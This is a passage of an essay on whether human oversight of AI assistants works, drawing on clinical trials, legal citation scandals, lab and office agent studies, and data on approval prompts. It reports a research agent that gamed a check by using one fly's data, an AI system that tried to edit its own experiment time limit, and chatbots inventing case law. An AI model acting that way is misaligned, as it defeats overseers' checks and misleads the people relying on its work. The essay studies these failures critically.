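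Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can rule out a very large benefit but not a small one. An expert panel more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be appropriate, which fits the earlier study, but the trial did not show a measurable improvement in patients' health.

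The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. So clinicians were free to disregard AI Consult and usually did so, at least in part. But the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if the panel faulted every outright refusal, refusals would account for less than a third of the choices it faulted. Most of the rest must have come from clinicians who followed some of the advice but left out something important.

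A clinician may know things that the record does not contain, such as what the patient can afford, so the panel was not necessarily right every time. Still, these figures are hard to read as a success for human judgement. The design left the decision to the clinician and gave her good advice at the right moment, yet she often made a decision that experienced family physicians would not defend. Korom told TIME after the first study that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool.

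### Notes that a clinician must sign

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The clinician checks the note, which remains a draft until she signs it, so she decides what enters the record. In AI Consult, the program checks the person's work instead.

The evidence on signed AI drafts includes a small pilot trial from Japan, which Agweyu and colleagues cite. Takayama and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate notes with a clinician in the loop. These notes were better than notes clinicians wrote alone in every respect they rated, and were no less accurate. This is encouraging about the average note, but a clinician could still occasionally sign a note without noticing a wrong dose, and her signature doesn't show how much of the note she read.

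Clinicians have one big advantage over other people who check AI drafts, because they were present at the visit. A doctor who signs the note straight afterwards can compare it with what she remembers, but if she signs twenty notes at the end of the day, she remembers much less of each visit. Omissions are particularly hard to catch, because a draft that leaves out the patient's mention of chest pain may still contain only true sentences.

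The designer of an AI medical scribe could give the clinician more help than a signature box. The scribe could link each sentence of the note to the moment in the recording that supports it, and list symptoms that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out. It could also leave the dose blank so that she has to enter it herself. This would add a few seconds where a mistake is most dangerous.

### Lawyers and invented citations

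Assistants for lawyers search for cases, summarise them and draft briefs. The lawyer decides what to tell the court, mainly because professional duty requires it. In July 2024, the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how this duty applies to generative AI. Lawyers may use such tools, but they remain responsible for the work and must review the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The standard is stricter for court filings. A federal appeals court had already held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

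Courts have received many citations to cases that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the Paris law lecturer Charlotin, includes an early example from June 2023, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed case law that ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, the database held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In late October 2026, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) put the public count above 2,000.

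Charlotin's count includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed. It is impossible to work out how often the duty to check succeeds without knowing how many filings involved AI. The database does show that the duty has failed many times, and that the failures continued despite three years of publicity.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts what followed. When the court ordered him to explain himself, his explanation contained another false citation, and he then submitted a further brief with one more invented case. He admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. By his own account he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations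 himself. In February 2026 the judge wrote that she did not oppose using AI to assist with legal research and writing, but she found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000 towards the other side's costs.

### Why the duty to check was not enough

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* behaved unusually badly, but the pressures on him were ordinary. If it takes ten minutes to find a case and confirm that it supports the argument, checking 60 cases would take ten hours, which may be more than the assistant saved. A lawyer also can't tell from the draft which cases to check first, because an invented case has a plausible name, court and date, and looks the same on the page as the 46 cases that existed.

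Using another AI system to do the checking can go badly, as the three rounds of review show. Specialist products do not remove the problem either. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Later versions may do better, but a busy lawyer can easily justify not checking a tool that is usually right.

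The duty also works only when the person bound by it pays attention. In another New York case, involving the company LiveVideo, the lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed, though his typed signature was supposed to show that he had thought about them. One brief still contained a chatbot's remark introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court imposed sanctions, but National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the invented citations continued, even in the papers arguing against further sanctions.

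Training and office policy can fail as well. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief were not real, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

Some official responses add another duty to the existing one. According to UNC Law Library, a Florida court rule now requires filings to include a verification that the legal authorities exist and the citations are accurate. This may remind an honest lawyer to check, but it does not make checking quicker, and anyone who signed the brief without reading it can also sign the verification without checking the citations.

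Software can do part of the checking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that detects invented material, and a drafting program could run a similar check before exporting a brief. It could block the export if a citation matches no case in a legal database, much as a missing vital sign stops a clinician at Penda. This would have caught most of the 14 cases in *Flycatcher*, but not Brinsa's subcommittee chairman, whose cases were real. A person who has read the case should judge whether it says what the brief claims, so the program should open the relevant passage beside the sentence that relies on it, which would cut the lawyer's time per case from ten minutes to one.

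### The fly that stood in for the group

Scientists who use agents face a harder version of the lawyer's problem, because a correct result can still be unacceptable. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and examines whether scientists would accept how the agents carried them out. The agent plans and runs the analysis, and the scientist decides whether the method is sound.

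In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only the number. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

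The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, can quickly spot some mistakes without reading any code. For a task about how flies walk, he plots the positions of a left leg and a right leg over a couple of seconds. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

Even so, a plot can look right when the analysis is wrong. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without an error and the curves keep their shape. Ryo can spot the mistake only if he already knows to look for it.

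The obvious remedy is for the scientist to specify the method beforehand, which would also leave more of the decision to her. The team argued about how much detail to include. A very short prompt leaves the agent to guess at the method, while a very detailed one takes a lot of work to write, and the project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test of the agent. In a small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the short prompt and cost more to run with the long one. Giving the agent the solution wouldn't be a problem in everyday research, but a scientist who has to spell out every step gains little by delegating the analysis.

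Checking everything afterwards is not practical either. In an example from Passi and Singh, the five agents that make up the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who wanted to know how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

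They argue that intervention helps only when a person knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can control what it is allowed to do. In the products they observed, builders worked mostly on ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fly experiment, clicking on the average could have shown that it came from one animal.

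Limits set in advance must also be ones the agent cannot change, or they will not reliably constrain it. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, it limited how long each experiment could run. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiment faster.

Passi and Singh studied a team whose job was to look for failures, so their cases are not evidence of how common such failures are in everyday research. But the cases show that reviewing the output, which is what most people mean by checking, can miss the part of the work that a scientist is responsible for.

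### Where office users lose hold

The biologists could at least read the code and recognise a good analysis, whereas the 31 people Shome and colleagues watched had never used an agent before. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Each person did two of them, spending 20 minutes on each. The decisions that were theirs to make concerned taste and money, such as which flight to take or which slides they would be willing to present.

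Some users lost control before the agent had started. They did not know what it could do or how long it would take, so they treated the first prompt as a gamble they had to get right. People who tried to give it one step at a time found that it treated the first step as the whole job. Others had trouble once it was running. One participant wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it worked, but some users were afraid that interrupting would make it lose its place.

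Both agents had a "Take Over" button, which let the user operate the agent's browser directly. This is a good feature by Shneiderman's principles, but it gives people no power if they misunderstand what it is for. When Operator asked people to take over so that they could sign in to a slide-making website, at least one user thought it was asking her to make the slides, and complained that it was handing back the job she had given it.

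Errors were often invisible. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational fault. Operator tended to freeze without a message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed, or blamed their own computer. Manus, by contrast, logged its actions in a fast stream of entries such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element", and people who wanted to follow the work could not pick out the steps that mattered.

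Users also lost control when they wanted to change the finished result. Several thought it would be quicker to start again than to have the agent correct its work. They wanted to edit the slides by hand, and many wanted to choose their own flights because their preferences about price, stops and departure times were too complicated to put into a prompt. A list of flights showing the trade-offs would have served them better than a finished itinerary.

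Despite this, participants mostly rated the agents' usability as good or excellent. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may be part of the reason, and they had deliberately chosen easy tasks. But the ratings should also worry anyone who hopes the market will produce controllable assistants by itself, because people can be delighted with a product they can't control, at least until it does something they mind.

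### What workers want to keep

If users are to keep some decisions, a designer needs to know which ones they care about. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of the tasks they do on computers. They also asked 52 AI experts what the agents of early 2025 could manage. To describe the answers they devised the Human Agency Scale:

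| Level | Part played by the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None: the agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input, for the best results |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent cannot complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent cannot function |

Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after the survey had prompted them to think about their jobs and what they enjoyed. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. They were least willing in the arts, design and media, where they rated only 17.1% of tasks positively. One participant wanted help with tedious workflow but "no content creation". Editors were the only occupation with most tasks at H5. Across all occupations, the tasks that workers rated H5 involved a lot of communication with other people.

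On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so that gap has probably widened. A company that automates everything agents can do will therefore automate many tasks that its employees want to take part in.

H3 was the most common preference, dominant in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of the potential for collaboration between people and agents. The finding seems at first to conflict with Shneiderman's view that a computer should not be anyone's partner.

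The survey's wording makes the result less clear. It asked how much collaboration with the AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and the answer that counted as H3 was "moderate collaboration needed". That answer is more a judgement about what the task requires than a wish. It also doesn't imply equality, since a surveyor could truthfully answer that her work needs moderate collaboration with a laser scanner. Some people may have chosen H3 because they were unsure, as it is the middle of a five-point scale.

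Workers' own words are closer to the tool view. In recorded interviews, 23.0% described AI as a supportive assistant, and one of them imagined having it do research and reviewing every answer themselves. About as many wanted systems with a specific role, such as a program that checks the quality of genetic sequencing data and flags suspicious samples. Another 16.5% wanted some of their work fully automated. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes similar findings from workshops with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries, who often expected AI to do menial work under human review.

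The common wish for partnership mostly fits the tool view, provided that "partnership" means staying involved in the work. It would conflict with that view if workers wanted the AI to share the final decision or the blame, which the survey did not cover. *From Tool to Agent* warns that studies of preferences record what workers would like AI to do, while workers whose employer has already installed a system have to work within whatever authority it leaves them.

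### Comparing the designs

| Assistant | What the professional decides | What the design contributes | What depends on diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Diagnosis and treatment | A warning with a reason, before the next step | Judging the warning |
| AI scribe | What enters the record | A draft that waits for a signature | Noticing errors and omissions |
| Legal assistant | What to tell the court | A draft, sometimes with links to sources | Reading every case |
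| Laboratory agent | Whether the method is sound | Files and logs | Reconstructing the method |
| Operator and Manus | Which result to use | A live view and a "Take Over" button | Following the log and noticing faults |

Nearly all of these designs leave the last step to a person, who prescribes, signs, files or presents. This is the easiest feature to build but the weakest on its own, because it guarantees only that somebody could have stopped the mistake. Far fewer designs show the person where to look. AI Consult does this with colours, while Ryo had to make his own plot and the lawyers had nothing comparable.

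Measures of whether people use the control they have are even rarer. Penda counted the visits that ended with a red alert, and so discovered that its clinicians were passing over good advice. A law firm could count how many of the cases cited in a brief someone opened before it went out. The firm would learn more from that count than from a signed statement that everyone had complied with the policy, though lawyers would no doubt resent it, and some would open the cases without reading them.

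The order of work matters as much as any of these features. At Penda, the clinician makes her own judgment before the program checks it. If she ignores every alert, her patients get roughly the care they would have had without the tool. When the program works first and the professional fails to check its output, nobody has thought about the matter, as happened with the 14 cases in *Flycatcher*. A lawyer could adopt Penda's order by writing the argument herself and using the program to look for mistakes and missing authorities. She would give up most of the time that a drafting assistant saves, so it makes sense to reserve this approach for the parts of a brief that could lose the case.

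## Do people decide better with an assistant?

Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult than without it, but the trials did not measure how well the program would have done by itself. They could therefore show augmentation, which means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, but not synergy, which means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a lawyer finds 70% of the risky clauses in a contract by herself, her program finds 90%, and together they find 80%. The program has augmented her work, but there is no synergy, and her client would have been safer relying on the program alone.

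### What 420 papers found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.53. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it.

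Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by a g of 0.35. This benchmark is slightly harsh, because the higher scorer in a given experiment may have been partly lucky, but the shortfall is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason. When the researchers left out the experiments with the most unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

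The same three researchers published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly of older systems that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. People working with those systems did better than people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the system, by 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern has held despite the change in technology. The shortfall was larger in 2026, but its plausible range of 0.18 to 0.52 includes the 2024 figure, so the increase doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

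The strongest predictor of how much AI helped people was which of the two did better alone. In the 2026 analysis, people gained a lot from an AI that was better than they were and little from one that was worse. The earlier analysis also looked at synergy, meaning whether people and AI together beat either alone. According to the summary by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) in *Confirmation bias*, they usually did when the person was stronger, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. These findings suggest that a better AI helps people more but makes it harder for them to improve on what it does alone.

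People also gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, and only this way of working was associated with more synergy too. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested each feature separately, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the others in many ways.

The averages also hide large differences between studies. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and in the new analysis it was over 92% for both comparisons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was even higher in 2024, at 97.7%. A particular hospital or law firm therefore can't predict its own results from either average. The finding on synergy also rests on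 only 54 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may be studying tasks they already suspect it does well.

### How a reviewer can add errors

A competent person can make a good system worse by checking its answers. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an insurance claim is valid, and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every answer and overrides 120. She corrects 40 errors but also changes 80 correct answers to wrong ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 140.

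This reviewer can tell good answers from bad ones much better than chance. If she had picked 120 answers to override at random, only about 12 would have been errors, and the total number of errors would have risen to 196. But an override helps only if the AI was wrong, so to reduce errors overall, she has to be right about that in more than half of the cases she overrides. With more than two possible answers, she has to be right even more often, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

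The standard also gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its correct answers that she overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of errors when:

h × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, e is 10% and h is 40%, so her overrides help only if she rejects less than about 4.4% of the correct answers. She rejected 8.9%. If a better AI gets only 20 answers wrong and she still catches 40% of them, she must reject fewer than eight of the 980 correct answers, or about 0.8%, to help. A reviewer who was useful with the earlier AI could therefore do harm with the better one, even if she reviews just as well as before.

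The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor may reasonably override the AI's advice and order several biopsies to find one cancer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI called CORA, with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

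This is a clear case of augmentation, but the study's counts imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. In these cases, the physicians rejected a correct answer from CORA 61 times and a wrong one 31 times, so about a third of their rejections were justified, as in the insurance example.

### Physicians with a language model

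Much of the evidence about professionals comes from randomised trials in which physicians work through written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they gave for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

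That trial is now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians had to write their own. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 physicians that began at about the same time, those with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment and testing but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in this trial too, physicians with GPT-4 did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone.

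Later results vary widely. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, mentions a gain of 27.5 percentage points in a trial that included training in using AI. A gain this large suggests that Goh's participants lacked skills as well as good advice. A more recent study shows in detail how physicians assisted by an AI can perform worse than the AI alone.

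Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice. In a randomised study added in 2026, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They used no AI for two cases, could use GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or inappropriate, so the researchers could score both what a plan included and what it left out.

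Physicians wrote better plans when they had AI, but they still scored below the leading models alone. Some did not use the AI at all, and those who did exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that physicians did not include in their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations.

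So the physicians knew useful things that the AI had missed, and they could have achieved synergy. They did not because they left out good advice, as Penda's clinicians often did. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since it could count a follow-up visit as missing if a physician took it for granted and did not write it down, but the same rule applied to the models.

### When the advice is wrong

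People also follow bad advice, so encouraging physicians who ignore good advice to trust the AI more could lead to other errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

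According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each.

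The trial shows that a course in critical evaluation and the freedom to ignore the AI did not protect physicians from confident mistakes. It cannot show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none, because both groups had an AI, although the KAUST announcement wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. An assistant that is wrong half the time is also much worse than any a hospital would buy.

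Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

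How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists became less accurate with its help in 32. For a hospital, choosing an accurate system may prevent more harm than training staff to be sceptical. But a rare error is still dangerous to the patient, and a pathologist who has seen fifty correct suggestions in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

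A natural remedy is to show the evidence behind each answer so that people can check it. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. Citations should have this effect, but when physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, and in only 8 of 23 cases if they did.

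These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the result casts some doubt on treating a link to the source as a sufficient safeguard, since a source can be real and relevant without settling the question.

A more promising remedy is to flag doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the planted-error design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

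The lights helped people decide what to check closely, much as AI Consult's colours do. But researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than naturally occurring ones, which several models might share. The physician also depends on AI for both the recommendation and the warning about it.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Penda's clinicians form their own opinion before the program comments on it. The idea of deliberately designing an interface this way owes much to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested "cognitive forcing", or designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. In one version, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, and in others they had to wait for the answer or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were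 simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which makes them hard to sell. These designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them least.

In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians were randomly assigned to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its view with the physician's, point out disagreements and comment on both views. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Neither group beat the AI alone, whose score the paper gives as 87% in the main results and 90% in the abstract.

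The group that saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. That counts against a rule that people should always judge first. However, the AI in this trial was usually right, and the researchers did not plant any errors. Judging first is meant to protect people when the AI is wrong, so a trial with mostly good advice would show its drawbacks and little of its benefit.

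Clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. In the transcripts, the AI's analysis unexpectedly seemed to shift towards those answers, although it had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use and may make the clinician more confident in a mistake. A designer can avoid this by having the AI record its own analysis before it receives the clinician's.

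Judging first doesn't always stop people from being persuaded either. All the physicians in Chanda's study had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned 15 of the 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support CORA's mistake.

Recchia and colleagues tried another way of making people think. They gave 192 participants difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, participants searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

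These designs shift the balance between two mistakes, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and which mistake does more harm.

### Advice aimed at what the person does not know

People assisted by an algorithm sometimes decide better than both people alone and the algorithm alone. An earlier review found this in 16 of the 53 articles that reported how all three performed. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that the others fall short because designers train an algorithm to make the best decision by itself, then present its output to a person as if it were the best advice. The best advice depends on what the person already knows and when she will follow it.

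They tested this with a hiring game in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw which role each applicant wanted, but only the algorithm had data on their personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made the best possible use of the role alone would be right 76% of the time, as would an algorithm that used only the personality type.

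The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring applicants of every personality type in which at least half were good, including type E. But many of the good type E applicants were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire without any advice. Most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad. A second algorithm therefore excluded engineers from its calculations and recommended against hiring type E. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested versions of both algorithms that gave no advice on two personality types, leaving those decisions to the participant.

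| Advice that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, with silence on two types | 78.8% |
| Advice aimed at sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Aimed advice, with silence on two types | 80.1% |

All three redesigned algorithms produced synergy, meaning that participants who used them did better than people without advice and better than any algorithm could have done alone. People who used the ordinary algorithm did only as well as that algorithm alone. The highest score came from an algorithm that made a recommendation for every applicant, even though selective advice is often taken to mean advice that the system sometimes withholds. Its advantage over the version that withheld some recommendations was too small to be statistically reliable.

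Participants overrode the most successful advice in about a quarter of their decisions, more often than they overrode the ordinary algorithm's advice. Many of these overrides were correct, because the participants knew that all engineers were good and the algorithm advised against some of them. They passed the test that the insurance reviewer failed, because they had a fact that the system lacked and knew when it was decisive.

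McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly how role and personality determined an applicant's quality, and they showed this to the participants. Such knowledge is rarely available in real work. A firm that wants to aim its contract assistant in this way would have to find out which clauses its lawyers misjudge. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the firm has records only of decisions made without advice, the assistant should generally learn from the mistakes in those decisions, not just from which contracts turned out well.

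Aimed advice also raises a question of honesty. The algorithm advised "Do not hire" for a type E applicant whose role it did not know because that recommendation was most likely to improve the participant's decision, not because it was the algorithm's best prediction about the applicant. Participants could read how their algorithm worked, so nobody deceived them, but a manager who took such advice for a plain prediction would misunderstand her tool. A designer who follows Shneiderman would have to state what the advice assumes, for example that the manager will judge engineers herself.

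### What human control adds

Shneiderman promises that supertools will enhance what people can do. On average, the evidence supports him, but it does not support the further claim that decisions are best when a person has the last word. In most experiments that also tested the person and the AI separately, the two together made more mistakes than the better one alone, and the better one is increasingly the AI.

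A defender of human-centred AI can fairly object to the tests. A written case gives the AI everything the physician knows, but in a clinic her main advantage is that she can see how ill the patient looks. Most of the trials also only let people accept or reject a finished answer. Heer's translators had much finer control, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Nobody has yet run a large trial that gives physicians or lawyers the same AI with different degrees of control and compares the quality of their decisions.

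The first objection may weaken with time. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They found that knowledge the model lacked had probably helped, and suggested that some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions that only people can answer. Knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a client said on the phone this morning, should keep its value for longer.

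An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are helping by recording each override, having someone who doesn't know which answer came from the AI judge the case later, and counting how often the reviewer was right. If reviewers are right in fewer than half of these cases, the organisation could restrict overrides to cases where the reviewer can name a fact that the system did not have. It might still want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as responsibility, but it would then know how many extra errors that choice causes.

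## Is a person who approves an agent's actions in control of them?

The physicians in those trials judged one finished answer at a time. An agent takes many steps before it has an answer, and any of them may do damage, so designers often make it ask the user for approval before it acts. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from programming, because software developers were the first to use agents in large numbers.

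Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why customers cannot log in to her company's website. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, and then proposes a command that installs a missing component. An approval prompt shows her the command. She can allow it, refuse it, or let the agent run commands of that kind without approval from then on. The agent waits until she answers. This makes her a human in the loop in the strict sense and puts the agent at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked like this by default until August 2026.

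A person who approves each of an agent's steps may have less control than the approval prompt seems to give her. Her control depends on whether the prompt includes enough information for her to decide, and on whether she is still reading the prompts when a dangerous command appears.

### What users do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of plans the agent shows them for approval.

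The 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 in 100 commands were harmless and useful. A user may also send back a good plan just to add a detail. Still, it makes sense that people push back more on plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, so the developer can compare it with what she wants. To judge a command, she has to work out what a line of code would do to files she may not have in mind.

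*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it permits whatever the script does. The prompt shows the command but not the files it will change, so it does not meet Shneiderman's demand that users see the objects an action affects.

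Many people eventually stop answering an agent's permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off, so nobody was reviewing the agent's commands before it ran them.

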